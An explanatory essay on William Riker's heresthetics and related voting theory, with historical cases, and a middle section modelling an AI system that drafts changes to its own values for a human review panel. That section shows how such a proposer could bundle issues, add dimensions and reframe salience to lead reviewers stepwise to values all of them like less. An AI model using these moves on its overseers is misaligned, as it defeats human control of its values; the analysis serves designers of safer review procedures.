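# Heresthetic manipulation: adding dimensions, regrouping questions and reframing choices, with an AI system as the one who drafts them

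## What heresthetics is

Heresthetics is the art of winning a decision by restructuring the choice without changing the preferences of the people deciding. A practitioner might add an option to the ballot, change the order of the votes, or raise an aspect of the issue that nobody was discussing. The American political scientist William H. Riker (1920–1993) coined the word in the early 1980s and worked on the subject for the rest of his life.

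Riker spent most of his career at the University of Rochester, where he chaired the political science department from 1962 to 1977. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001), in *William Harrison Riker*, credit him with bringing game theory and social choice theory into the study of politics. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and social choice theory is the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one collective decision. In his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*, Riker used social choice theory to attack the belief that democracy leads to especially representative policies. He thought democracy's great advantage was that voters could easily remove their rulers. That raised the question of what politicians do to avoid removal, and heresthetics was his answer.

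The term "heresthetic" dates from 1983 or earlier. Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, cites his own 1983 chapter for it, although Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle date the coinage to a 1984 article. Accounts of the etymology also differ. *Heresthetics*, a page on Marc Hudson's website, traces the word to a Greek root for choosing and electing, while Wiktionary's *heresthetic* derives it from "heresy", which itself goes back to the Greek *hairesis*, a choice. Riker's definitions concern choosing and have nothing to do with unorthodox belief.

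### The contrast with rhetoric

Riker explained heresthetics by comparing it with rhetoric, his name for winning by persuasion. He wrote in 1984 that a rhetorician converts people by argument, while heresthetics means "structuring the situation so that others accept it willingly". In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), in a passage that Wiktionary quotes, he added logic and grammar to the comparison. Logic concerns the truth-value of sentences, grammar their value for communication, rhetoric their value for persuasion, and heresthetics their "strategy-value". In a later essay, quoted in *Comment*, a response to his work on the ratification of the American Constitution, he wrote that conviction is "at best secondary or not involved at all" in heresthetics.

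His 1996 definition, which Körösényi (2010) quotes in *Stuck in Escher's staircase*, is harsher: the structure of the situation compels even unwilling people to support the heresthetician's purpose. People can vote "willingly" and still be "compelled" in this sense, because each person freely picks the better of the options on offer but might have wished for other options or a different order.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cleo sit on the board of a small library that has money for one project. They rank the proposed projects as follows.

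| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Longer hours | New books | Roof repair |
| Ben | New books | Roof repair | Longer hours |
| Cleo | Roof repair | Longer hours | New books |

The board decides by majority vote between two projects at a time. Members vote for the one they rank higher, two votes win, and the winner faces the remaining project. Ana sets the agenda and wants longer hours. If she relied on rhetoric, she would have to persuade Ben or Cleo to prefer longer hours to the roof. She can instead say nothing and put books against the roof in the first vote. Books win with the votes of Ana and Ben, and longer hours then beat books with the votes of Ana and Cleo. If the first vote had been between the roof and longer hours, with all three members' rankings unchanged, the roof would have won and then lost to books.

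The two arts are seldom so separate in real politics. In Riker's own study of how the Constitutional Convention of 1787 chose a method for electing the president, the same delegates used argument and manoeuvre together.

### Three devices

Riker's best-known list has three devices: agenda control, strategic voting and the manipulation of dimensions. Ana used agenda control, the power to decide which options come to a vote, in what order and under what procedure.

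Strategic voting means voting against one's true ranking to get a better final result. Ben could have used it to stop Ana, whose agenda leads the board to longer hours, his worst outcome. If he votes for the roof in the opening round, although he prefers books, the roof reaches the final and beats longer hours, giving him his middle option. If Ana expects her colleagues to look ahead like this, she should open with the roof against longer hours and keep books for last. Cleo then sees that the roof would lose to books in the final, so she votes for longer hours in the opening round, and longer hours go on to beat books. Ana's best order therefore depends on whether her colleagues vote sincerely or strategically, and a good heresthetician has to know which they will do.

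In the manipulation of dimensions, an issue dimension is a scale on which options differ and that voters care about, such as cost or how well a building serves disabled visitors. Suppose Ben has always cared about disabled visitors, but the board has so far compared the projects only by how many readers they would please. A colleague who proposes also judging them by accessibility may change Ben's vote without giving him any new concern. Riker regarded inventing such viewpoints as a creative act, and Körösényi calls it the most interesting of Riker's devices.

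It is also the device that fits his definition least well. Körösényi argues that heresthetics does change preferences, at least indirectly, because a new dimension of judgement alters how much weight people give to their existing concerns and what those concerns mean for the options in front of them. He notes the opposite view, held by Gerry Mackie among others, that the devices alter only the context of a decision. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a preference. Mentioning accessibility has changed Ben's ranking of the three projects but not his underlying concerns, more of which the board is now taking into account. Formal models of voting treat these underlying concerns as fixed, and if they are what "preferences" means, Riker's contrast with rhetoric holds. Agenda control and strategic voting do not raise this question because they leave the rankings unchanged.

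Körösényi counts five types in Riker's work rather than three: introducing a new alternative, putting a new issue on the agenda, manipulating the voting procedure, voting strategically, and altering the dimension of judgement. Most of the extra types fall under agenda control in the three-type list, though a new issue can also add a new dimension.

### When a majority has a settled favourite

Agenda control worked for Ana because a majority of the board preferred longer hours to books, books to the roof, and the roof to longer hours. Social choice theorists call this a majority cycle. It can occur even when every member's ranking is consistent, and it means that whichever project wins, two of the three members would have preferred some other one.

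Many decisions have no such cycle. Suppose the board is choosing only how many hours a week to open, and Ben wants 20, Cleo 30 and Ana 45. These are their ideal points, the positions they like best. Assume each prefers a number closer to their ideal point to one farther away. Cleo is the median voter because as many people want more hours than she does as want fewer. Her 30 hours beat any higher number, because she and Ben prefer 30, and any lower number, because she and Ana do. An option that wins every such pairwise contest is a Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied these votes. An option that loses all of them is a Condorcet loser. If the only proposals are 20, 30 and 45, then 45 is the Condorcet loser, because Ben and Cleo would both vote for 30 over 45, and also for 20 over 45, since Cleo's 30 is closer to 20. The choice among the three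 projects had neither a Condorcet winner nor a Condorcet loser.

If a Condorcet winner is on the agenda and people vote sincerely, nobody can defeat it by changing the order of the votes. The economist Anthony Downs built his 1957 model of party competition on this logic. With one dimension, politicians who want office move towards the median voter. Körösényi observes that such a model leaves little for political leadership to do.

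The reach of heresthetics therefore depends partly on how often majorities lack a settled favourite. Questions of who gets what are prone to this problem. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo divide a dollar by majority vote, starting from 50 cents each for Ana and Ben. Cleo can offer Ana 60 and keep 40, so both gain. Ben can then offer Cleo 60 and keep 40. No division is safe, because two people can always take the third person's share and split it. Yet Mackie (2009), in *Strategic voting and agenda control*, points out that Riker himself, in 1982, called uncontrived cycles "quite rare" and accepted that fairly mild agreement about the issue dimension guarantees a Condorcet winner.

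The word "uncontrived" is important here. In his 1984 article Riker also held that when people can judge a question by several different standards, almost certainly no outcome can win a majority against every other. The two statements are compatible, since a group usually has a settled favourite when its members share one scale but not when they apply several. But the number of scales in use is one of the things a heresthetician tries to change, so the rarity of natural cycles is only limited reassurance.

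When a decision contains several questions, a member has separable preferences if her view on each question stays the same however the others turn out. If Cleo wants evening opening whether or not the library hires a second librarian, her preferences on the two questions are separable. If she wants evening opening only with the second librarian, they are not, and a vote on evening opening alone forces her to guess how the other vote will go. Whoever decides whether the two questions come up together or separately then has some influence over her answer.

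### Who writes the options

Textbook voting theory usually starts from a fixed list of options. Riker thought that this left out the most important part of politics. He described a process in which people invent, revise and discard alternatives until nearly the end, and the winning one may not exist when the debate opens. He distinguished the possible alternatives from the smaller set that circumstances would allow, which he called feasible, and the feasible ones from the still smaller set that participants actually consider. Even when the options are fixed, a committee of eleven that decides by majority has more than a thousand possible winning coalitions, and each might produce a different result.

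He saw no conflict between this creativity and a science of politics. Institutions limit what can happen, and people pursue their goals within those limits. He saw heresthetics as a further step, in which participants adjust the situation to improve their chances. He expected to find patterns in it because the people who stay in politics mostly want to win.

The same structure would appear if an AI system drafted changes to its own values and people decided whether to accept them. Riker wrote about conventions, legislatures and campaigns, so applying heresthetics to this case extends his idea.

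When an AI system drafts the options, it is the proposer. The people who approve or reject its drafts are the reviewers, and several reviewers form a panel. They vote on value changes, which are amendments to the values that developers have written down for the system or trained into it. Each vote is between the draft and the status quo, which is whatever stays in force if the draft fails. Every approval changes the status quo. The baseline is the set of values in force before the first draft of the series, so it stays fixed.

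The difference matters even on a panel of three. If the reviewers had the library board's rankings and longer hours were the baseline, they would vote two to one to switch to the roof, then two to one to switch from the roof to books. Two of the three would then prefer the baseline to books, even though a majority had approved each step.

The proposer chooses which issue dimensions the draft mentions, such as whether it presents a relaxed rule as a matter of helpfulness, safety or both. It can submit its changes separately or bundle several questions into a single yes-or-no vote. It also chooses the wording, which can matter because people sometimes choose differently when the same option is described differently (psychologists call this a framing effect). Reviewers consider only the alternatives they receive. Unless they can write amendments, they cannot vote for a feasible change that they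 would have preferred but the proposer left out.

Riker's devices do not all work the same way when an AI system writes the drafts. The system has no vote, so only the reviewers can vote strategically, and they are poorly informed for it. Ben could outwit Ana because he knew the whole agenda in advance, but a reviewer who sees one draft at a time does not know what the final round will be. A majority cycle needs at least three people, so a single reviewer with a consistent ranking cannot cycle as the library board did. The selection of dimensions, the bundling and the wording can still influence one person.

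None of this requires the system to want to win. Riker's politicians did, which explained why they searched so hard for the right structure. But once a structure is in place, its effect doesn't depend on why it was chosen. Longer hours would have won under Ana's agenda even if a clerk had picked the same order at random.

Rewording a choice is a borderline case of heresthetics. If a description changes what a reviewer believes an amendment does, it is rhetoric, or deception if the new belief is false. When she understands the amendment equally well under either description, and the wording affects only which of her existing concerns she applies to it, the case is much closer to what Riker meant by heresthetics.

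## How a new issue dimension defeats a stable majority position

A panel of three reviewers, A, B and C, has to decide how readily an AI system should override a user's wish for the user's own good. They score this from 0 (never) to 10 (very readily). A's ideal point is 2, B's is 4 and C's is 9. The baseline is 4, and the proposer has drafted a change to 6.

The draft fails 1–2, with only C in favour. B is the median reviewer, as Cleo was when the library board chose its opening hours, and the baseline is B's ideal point, so no other override score can win a majority against it.

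Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, credit the general result to the economist Duncan Black's 1948 work. Black assumed single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has a best position and likes options less the farther they lie from it on either side. The result holds however quickly the liking falls off. A might detest a move to 6 and B barely mind it, and the panel would still reject it. But the result does not carry over to options that differ in more than one dimension, so a proposer who cannot win on one scale can try adding another.

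### Two approved changes and where they lead

Suppose the proposer's next draft also changes how much of its reasoning the system volunteers to users, again on a scale from 0 to 10. The reviewers have always had views about this, but no earlier draft addressed it. A wants very little (1), B a great deal (9) and C a moderate amount (5), which is also the baseline. With the override score written first, the ideal points are A (2,1), B (4,9) and C (9,5), and the baseline is (4,5).

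We assume that each reviewer prefers the option nearer their ideal point, and that a one-point gap matters equally to them on both scales. To find which option is nearer, we square the gap on each scale and add the squares. A is 2 away from the baseline on overriding and 4 away on reasoning, which gives 4 + 16 = 20. Taking the square root would give the ordinary distance, but it would not change which option is nearer.

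| Option | A (2,1) | B (4,9) | C (9,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,5), the baseline | 4 + 16 = 20 | 0 + 16 = 16 | 25 + 0 = 25 |
| (6,5), more overriding only | 16 + 16 = 32 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| (4,7), more reasoning only | 4 + 36 = 40 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 25 + 4 = 29 |
| (6,7), both together | 16 + 36 = 52 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| (8,3) | 36 + 4 = 40 | 16 + 36 = 52 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

More overriding alone still loses to the baseline 1–2, with only C in favour, and so does more reasoning alone, with only B in favour. The draft that combines them passes 2–1, because B's number falls from 16 to 8 and C's from 25 to 13.

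B and C have in effect made a trade without speaking to each other. B accepts a little more overriding than B wants in return for a large improvement on reasoning, where the baseline was far from B's ideal point. C accepts a little more explanation than C wants in return for a large improvement on overriding. If the panel had voted on the two halves separately, it would have rejected both.

The status quo is now (6,7), and the proposer submits (8,3). This draft raises overriding again and cuts volunteered reasoning below its original level. B objects strongly. A, who lost the previous vote, welcomes the cut in explanations and moves from 52 to 40, while C moves from 13 to 5. The draft passes 2–1.

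A majority has approved both changes, yet in a direct vote between (8,3) and the baseline, the baseline would win 2–1, because A prefers it by 20 to 40 and B by 16 to 52. The three options form a majority cycle. The system now explains itself less than it did at the start, so the extra explanation that won B's vote is gone, and the override score has doubled from 4 to 8. On the override scale alone, the panel would have rejected 8 by 1–2, just as it rejected 6. A final vote between (8,3) and the baseline would have exposed the problem, but the procedure did not include one.

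### The symmetry that a safe position needs

The baseline in this example is the median on both scales, since the override ideals are 2, 4 and 9 and the reasoning ideals are 1, 5 and 9. This is why neither half of the combined draft could pass alone.

The combined draft moves diagonally, raising both scores by the same amount. For such a move, a reviewer's vote depends only on the sum of their two ideal scores. The sums are 3 for A, 13 for B and 14 for C, so the median is 13. The proposer has found a combined scale on which the baseline, with a sum of 9, is well below the median, and the draft (6,7), with a sum of 13, is exactly at it.

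Two dimensions can be combined into infinitely many scales of this kind, such as the sum of the two scores, their difference, or twice one score minus the other. A position is safe only if it is the median on all of them. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) express this geometrically in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, for an odd number of voters who each prefer whichever position is closer to their ideal point. A line is a median line if no more than half of the ideal points lie on either side of it. A position is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it.

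They trace the condition to the economist Charles Plott, who published it in 1967. In Plott's version, one voter's ideal point is the safe position, and the other voters form pairs whose ideal points lie in exactly opposite directions from it. Whenever one member of a pair would gain from a small move, the other would lose, and the voter in the middle opposes every move. In a panel of three, one reviewer's ideal point therefore has to lie on the straight line between the other two.

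Suppose the ideal points were (2,1), (4,5) and (6,9) instead. They lie on a line, so no draft could defeat a baseline of (4,5). But if the last reviewer's ideal point shifts slightly, to (7,9), the baseline loses 2–1 to a draft at (4.3, 4.8). *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* gives an example with a larger group, in which a slight change to one voter's preferences eliminates the safe position. On one dimension there is always a median, and a small shift in one person's opinion moves it a little or not at all, whereas in two dimensions such a shift usually leaves no safe position.

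The loss of safety can also be slight. In the shifted example, moving to (4.3, 4.8) lowers one supporter's squared distance from 20 to 19.73 and the other's from 25 to 24.93. A reviewer might reasonably overlook gains this small, or not think them worth a vote.

### McKelvey's theorem

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when no option is unbeaten, a finite series of drafts, each beating the one before it by majority vote, can lead from almost any starting point to any destination. The result assumes that options vary on at least two dimensions and that voters vote sincerely for whichever option is closer to their ideal point. Under these conditions, a proposer who knows everyone's ideal point can get any outcome. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences.

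*Agenda manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why informally, using a circle around each reviewer's ideal point that passes through the status quo. Each reviewer prefers any option inside their circle to the status quo, so any option inside the circles of a majority will win. The post argues that every proposal then has many others that would beat it, and the proposer can choose among them. After each vote the circles change size, and different circles overlap.

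"Any outcome" includes outcomes that all three reviewers like less than the original baseline. With (8,3) as the status quo, the proposer could next submit (0,6), under which the system never overrides anyone and explains itself slightly more than it did at the start. A's squared distance falls from 40 to 29 and B's from 52 to 25, so the draft passes 2–1. Three majority votes have then moved the panel to a position that is worse for every reviewer than the one it started from. Compared with the baseline, the squared distance has risen from 20 to 29 for A, from 16 to 25 for B and from 25 to 82 for C.

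Political scientists often call this the chaos theorem. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* argues that the name has misled many readers, including academics, into expecting random outcomes. McKelvey's proposer chooses a sequence of proposals that leads to the outcome she wants, and if she stops drafting, the outcome stays where it is.

Riker built a theory of political change on these results, and Nurmi (1983) makes a related criticism of it in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*. The theorems show what a proposer can do, and Nurmi calls it a non sequitur to infer from them what proposers will do. He thinks the results are more useful for judging institutions. Someone designing a review procedure for value changes, for example, wants to rule out certain outcomes, and so needs to know whether the procedure permits them, however rarely they happen.

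### How far each vote can move the outcome

McKelvey's proof does not limit how many votes a route may take. Feld and colleagues argue that the number of votes matters a great deal in practice. Their argument uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. If there is an unbeaten point, all the median lines cross there and the yolk shrinks to that point. The larger the yolk, the farther the group is from Plott's symmetry and the more freedom the proposer has to move the outcome.

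For the three reviewers, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of their ideal points. Its centre is near (5.3, 5.3) and its radius is about 2.1. The baseline lies about 1.3 from the centre, and the approved drafts lie about 1.9, 3.6 and 5.3 from it, so each vote has taken the panel farther out. The geometry limits how much a single vote can increase the distance from the centre to twice the yolk's radius, about 4.2 here.

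On scales from 0 to 10, that is hardly a restriction. Three people who disagree in three different directions are close to an ideal panel for a manipulative proposer. A group with a small yolk is much harder to lead away from the centre. Feld and colleagues conclude that the proposer would typically need an impractically long agenda, or one that swings wildly across the range of options. They add that moving outward is especially difficult when a rule limits how far each draft may depart from the status quo.

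### Greenberg's threshold

Another possible safeguard is to require more than a simple majority. The core is the set of options that no group of voters large enough to win under the voting rule would replace with another. Under simple majority, the core is empty for the three reviewers.

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found the voting threshold that prevents this. With d dimensions, the core always contains at least one option if approval requires more than d/(d+1) of the votes. That is more than 1/2 with one dimension (51 votes on a panel of 100), more than 2/3 with two (67 votes) and more than 3/4 with three (76 votes). With any lower threshold, some pattern of preferences leaves the core empty.

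Greenberg assumed that the set of options is compact and convex, which means that the scales have limits, the limits themselves are available, and any compromise between two available options is available too. He also assumed that preferences are continuous and convex, but not that people judge by distance. Continuity means that a very small change in an option never causes a sudden jump in how much somebody likes it. Convexity means that if a reviewer finds two drafts at least as good as the status quo, she finds every compromise between them at least as good too.

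Each new dimension gives people another direction in which to disagree, so a rule must require a larger majority for change to guarantee that some position is stable. With one dimension, two equal camps can pull in opposite directions, and neither has more than half the votes. With two dimensions, three equal camps can sit at the corners of a triangle. Wherever the status quo is, it lies off at least one side of the triangle, and the two camps at the ends of that side both gain from a move towards it. Together they have two-thirds of the votes, so if two-thirds is enough to approve a change, any position can be defeated. With three dimensions, four equal camps can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and three of the four will always agree on some move.

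On a small panel, the threshold can require unanimity. *Balancedness, nonemptiness of the core and the existence of a majority equilibrium* (1984) expresses the threshold as a number of voters: with n voters and d dimensions, a group that can force a change must have more than dn/(d+1) members. With three reviewers and two dimensions, that is more than two, so all three must approve. Under that rule, A would have blocked (6,7), and no other draft could have won all three votes because the baseline lies inside the triangle of ideal points.

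A non-empty core guarantees only that some option cannot be defeated. The current values may not be in the core, and if they are, they may not be good ones. A unanimity rule would also have protected a baseline of (9,5), C's ideal point, even though A and B both like it much less than (4,5).

The threshold needed to guarantee a core also depends on the number of issue dimensions, which the proposer can change. Suppose a developer requires nine votes from a panel of twelve because nine is enough to guarantee a core in two dimensions. If a proposer's draft adds a third dimension, the guarantee requires ten votes. The panel's members may still agree enough to avoid cycling, but the nine-vote rule no longer ensures it. Dividing the reviewers into several groups and requiring a majority in each does not solve the problem by itself. *Existence of a multicameral core* notes that the standard results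 still guarantee a core in only one dimension under such an arrangement.

Caplin and Nalebuff give a more hopeful result. Under certain restrictions on how people's preferences vary, no proposal can beat the average voter's ideal point if a change needs 64% of the vote, however many dimensions there are. Roughly, opinion has to form a single broad hump without separate camps. A large electorate may meet this condition, but three reviewers cannot, because each of them is a separate camp.

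### Adding a dimension, adding an option and making a dimension salient

The proposer might do three things to the panel that are easy to confuse. She might submit a draft that nobody had considered, make the drafts differ on a point where they had all been the same, or draw attention to a difference that was already there.

A new option does little by itself when the status quo is the median on the only dimension. Nurmi reports that Riker distinguished new alternatives, which work when some majority would already like to replace the current outcome, from new dimensions, which can upset a stable outcome. Riker also admitted that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The draft (6,7), for example, is both a new option and the first to vary the amount of reasoning.

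A new option can change the result more easily when people choose among several at once. In one of Nurmi's examples, the option with the most first-place votes wins, so a, with four votes, beats c, with three. A supporter of c then introduces d, which two of a's four supporters prefer to a, and c wins with its original three votes. Another option, b, would beat each rival in a pairwise vote both before and after d is added, but it never wins. A panel is open to this trick if it picks its favourite from a menu of drafts, but not if it votes on one draft at a time against the status quo.

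To add a dimension, the proposer has to change something reviewers care about that previous drafts left alone. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that a proposer can gain by including even an issue that is already settled exactly as she wants, because the added dimension creates new majorities she can use. On this view, a draft that reopens an uncontroversial part of a system's values deserves some attention even if the change looks harmless.

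Salience is the weight reviewers give to a dimension on which the options already differ. Suppose B gives squared differences on overriding a weight of 1 and squared differences on reasoning a smaller weight, w. The weighted squared distance from B's ideal point is then 16w for the baseline and 4 + 4w for the draft (6,7), so B prefers the draft only if w is greater than 1/3. If a well-written summary about transparency raises w from 1/5 to 1/2, B's vote changes although B's ideal point and the draft stay the same. C, by contrast, would reject the draft if reasoning mattered to C more than four times as much as overriding. Körösényi and Mackie disagreed about whether such a shift in weights counts as a change of preference. Changing salience is often the easiest of these moves for the proposer, because it requires no change to the draft.

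*The Structure of Heresthetical Power* (Moser, Patty and Penn, 2009) examines which additions can matter when voters look ahead. It treats a potential alternative as powerful only if introducing it can affect the group's decision, and it characterises which alternatives have this power. Its main tool is the Banks set, which contains the options that can win under some order of voting when everybody votes strategically and options are put against each other in successive votes, as they were on the library board. All three of the library's projects were in the set because each could win under a suitable order. When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. The paper also defines a smaller group of options within the Banks set, called the heresthetically stable set.

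*Heresthetics and choice from tournaments* (Moser, Fenn and colleagues, 2016) later corrected a small error in that work and described the stable set as the outcomes least open to manipulation of the issue dimension. The formal model, though, has no issue dimensions, only a list of options and the winner of each pairwise vote. A manipulator in this model adds an option, and a new dimension can enter only as the reason that option wins the votes it does.

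The 2016 paper also found that resistance to heresthetic manipulation conflicts with many properties people want from a voting method, notably majority support for the outcome. A rule that picks only the outcomes that are hardest to manipulate may therefore pick ones that majorities do not want.

### What the argument assumes about reviewers

In the worked example, each reviewer treats every vote as the last. B approved (6,7) without considering what might follow. If B had foreseen (8,3), which B likes far less than the baseline, B would have had good reason to reject (6,7). But Feld and colleagues observe that voters have no real alternative to voting sincerely when a proposer reveals one draft at a time. Ali and colleagues find that even when voters look ahead, a proposer who adapts her drafts as she goes can often get her way.

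The distance assumption affects the exact numbers more than the general conclusion, because McKelvey's 1979 result covers many other kinds of preference. The assumption does exclude some reasonable views. For example, B might accept more overriding only if the system explains itself each time. B's preferences would then not be separable, and circles around an ideal point would not describe them. The (8,3) draft would look even worse to B, and the proposer would need a different route.

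McKelvey also assumed that the proposer can submit any point in the space. Nurmi notes that a finite list of options may have a core even if the full space has none. If a developer's engineers could implement only the drafts at (6,5) and (4,7), the baseline would beat both and the panel would keep it. Written values are unlikely to be so restricted, since a capable drafter can usually find wording for a position in between.

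As Feld and colleagues note, two further assumptions favour the proposer, namely that she knows the reviewers' preferences and that they act on very small differences. A panel could adopt a policy of ignoring small differences. If reviewers approve a draft only when it brings them closer by more than the yolk's radius, the centre of the yolk cannot be defeated. The draft (6,7) would have failed this test, because it brings B only about 1.2 closer and C about 1.4, and the radius is 2.1. However, the test would also block many modest improvements.

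Finally, reviewers may refuse to care about the new dimension. B could decide that the panel met to discuss overriding and that longer explanations are irrelevant. If B's weight on reasoning stays below 1/3, (6,7) fails and the sequence never starts. A can refuse in the same way in the vote on (8,3), which A supports only if reasoning counts for more than 5/8 as much as overriding. The proposer therefore has to appeal to a concern the reviewers really have, since she cannot simply assign them one. The drawback of refusing is that if B gives no weight at all to volunteered reasoning, B will also have no objection to a draft that cuts it from 5 to 0.

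## Riker's historical cases and the dispute over them

Riker's evidence that politicians win by adding dimensions consists mostly of stories in *Liberalism Against Populism* and *The Art of Political Manipulation*. In the typical story, a losing politician raises a new issue that splits the winning side. Mackie re-examined these stories in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He had come to political science late, after years as an organiser and lobbyist for forestry workers. In the book's opening chapter, *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*, he recalls seeing plenty of crazy things in politics but nothing that supported Riker's models.

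### Nerve gas and the powers of the Senate

In 1970 the Defense Department planned to move nerve gas from Okinawa, a Japanese island under American administration, to a depot in Oregon. The route ran through Washington State, and Warren Magnuson, a senator from the state, backed an amendment to forbid the shipment. Most senators represented places far from the route, and Riker judged that Magnuson would have lost a debate about safety alone.

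Magnuson connected the shipment with the planned return of Okinawa to Japan. He argued that the administration was acting before the Senate had consented to a treaty. Senators who cared little where the gas went still wanted to protect the Senate's constitutional powers, and the Senate adopted the ban. Magnuson had drawn attention to another consequence of the amendment without changing its text, much as the summary about transparency did for reviewer B.

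The weak point in Riker's account is his judgement that Magnuson was going to lose. The Senate took no vote before Magnuson changed the argument, so nobody can tell how many senators he persuaded. Some may have voted for the ban because they feared the gas after thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah in 1968.

### School aid and the Powell amendment

In 1956 the House of Representatives considered a bill to pay for school construction. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to areas with segregated schools. This added desegregation, which divided the bill's northern and southern supporters, to a debate about federal spending. The House adopted the amendment by 229 to 197 and then rejected the amended bill by 227 to 199. Riker's count combines the two votes.

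| | For the amended bill | Against the amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| For Powell's amendment | 132 | 97 |
| Against Powell's amendment | 67 | 130 |

Most of the 130 who voted no twice were southern Democrats. Riker believed enough of them would have supported the original bill to pass it. If everyone who accepted the amended bill would also have accepted the original, the original bill would have needed only 15 more votes for a majority of these 426 members.

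The votes of the 97 members who supported the amendment and opposed the bill, most of them Republicans, are harder to interpret because they fit two explanations. These members may have opposed federal school aid but sincerely thought that any such aid should go only to desegregated schools. In that case the House had a majority cycle, since the amended bill beat the original, the original would have beaten the status quo, and the status quo beat the amended bill. Or they may not have wanted the amendment and supported it only to drive the southerners away from the bill, in which case they were voting strategically and the original bill was the Condorcet winner.

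Riker's first version of the story offered both explanations, as Mackie notes in *Assuming irrational actors* (2003), and his second dropped the cycle and kept the strategic voting. That left the question of why 132 members voted yes twice. If 17 of them had voted against the amendment, it would have failed, and they might have got their school aid. Riker answered that their constituents' irrational preferences prevented them from voting against it.

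Mackie replies that the same issues came to a vote in 1957, and the same legislators voted strategically against the desegregation amendment. He thinks this refutes Riker's second version. The 1957 vote does show that they could vote strategically, but 1956 was an election year and 1957 was not, so pressure from constituents may have eased. They had also seen a school bill fail in the meantime. If they learned from that, the amendment worked only once, which is less than Riker claimed but still a successful use of a new dimension.

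Powell wanted desegregation and had no need to plot against the bill. If the 97 were voting strategically, they were exploiting a dimension that he had introduced in good faith.

### Direct election of senators

Riker found a similar pattern in the campaign to let voters elect US senators, whom state legislatures then chose. By 1902 the House had repeatedly approved a constitutional amendment to allow this. That year Chauncey Depew, a New York Republican senator who opposed the change, proposed adding a provision to make voting qualifications uniform and give Congress power over the conduct of the elections. Southern Democrats favoured direct election but could not accept the addition, because their states were keeping Black citizens from voting. Northern Republicans found it awkward to oppose a protection for Black voters. Riker held that the manoeuvre delayed the reform for almost a decade.

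The issue returned in February 1911, when George Sutherland of Utah moved to preserve Congress's existing power over Senate elections. His amendment passed by 50 to 37. The Senate then voted 54 to 33 for direct election, four votes short of the required two-thirds. That June, with newly elected members seated, the Senate approved a version that also preserved federal power, by 64 to 24. The states ratified it in 1913 as the Seventeenth Amendment.

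Sutherland needed only a simple majority to attach his amendment, but the amended measure needed two-thirds to pass. Opponents could therefore defeat direct election without a majority against it, by making it unacceptable to a few of its supporters. The higher threshold protected the status quo, as Greenberg's theorem would suggest, but it also made a wrecking amendment easier to use. Raising the same dimension did not stop the reform a few months later, after the membership had changed.

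### Slavery and the Democratic majority

Riker's most ambitious case covers several decades. In his account, the Democrats and their Jeffersonian predecessors dominated national politics from 1800 with a coalition of northern and southern voters. Their opponents kept losing on economic questions and tried other issues until slavery split the coalition.

In 1846 President Polk asked Congress for money to help acquire territory from Mexico. Northern Democrats proposed an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to prohibit slavery in any land acquired this way. Riker claimed that the House at first ended up with its least-desired alternative, no appropriation and no proviso. He also claimed that there was a majority cycle among the appropriation, the appropriation with the proviso, and the status quo.

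Mackie (2003), in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, rejects both claims. The cycle depends on a vote that Riker misread in the congressional record, and it disappears when the vote is read correctly. Mackie attributes the initial failure of the appropriation to "mischiefs and blunders". The session was about to end, and the bill died in the Senate while a Massachusetts senator was still speaking, which could have happened whatever the legislators' preferences were.

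The proviso's origin also fits poorly with Riker's account, because David Wilmot was a Pennsylvania Democrat and so belonged to the dominant party. He and his northern allies had grievances against Polk, so they can count as a losing faction under Riker's theory. But if any unhappy member of a coalition counts as a loser, almost every new issue will have come from a loser.

Riker's next episode is the debate at Freeport, Illinois, in August 1858, between Abraham Lincoln and the Democrat Stephen Douglas, who were running against each other for the Senate. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled in the Dred Scott case that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. Lincoln asked Douglas whether the people of a territory could still lawfully exclude it. Saying no would offend voters in Illinois, while saying yes would offend the southern Democrats whose support Douglas needed to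 become president. He said yes and kept his Senate seat. In 1860 the Democrats split between Douglas, the northern candidate, and John Breckinridge, the southern one, and Lincoln won the presidency.

Riker admired the question as a trap that left Douglas no good answer. But Douglas had answered it the same way many times before, and he complained at Freeport that Lincoln had heard his answer from every stump in Illinois. He had already broken with the southern wing of his party over admitting Kansas as a slave state. The question may have drawn more attention to his position, but it is unlikely to have caused the split.

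For the 1860 election Riker again claimed a cycle, this time among Lincoln, Douglas and John Bell, a former Whig from Tennessee. According to *1860 and Electoral Systems*, a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post summarising Mackie's analysis, the cycle requires 75% of Lincoln's voters to have ranked Bell second. The post calls this exceptionally implausible, since Bell won only about 2% of the vote in the states Lincoln carried. Without the cycle, the national ranking is Douglas, Lincoln, Bell, Breckinridge, and Douglas wins under pairwise comparison, approval voting (where people vote for every candidate they find acceptable) and the Borda count (which awards points according to each voter's ranking).

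The popular vote shows how much the cycle depends on that assumption. Lincoln had 39.8%, Douglas 29.5%, Breckinridge 18.1% and Bell 12.6%. The second choices of Lincoln's voters matter only in a contest without Lincoln, so the doubtful part of the cycle is Bell's supposed victory over Douglas. If three-quarters of Lincoln's voters preferred Bell to Douglas, Bell would have about 42% and need roughly two-fifths of Breckinridge's voters for a majority. If half did, he would have about 32% and need nearly all of Breckinridge's voters.

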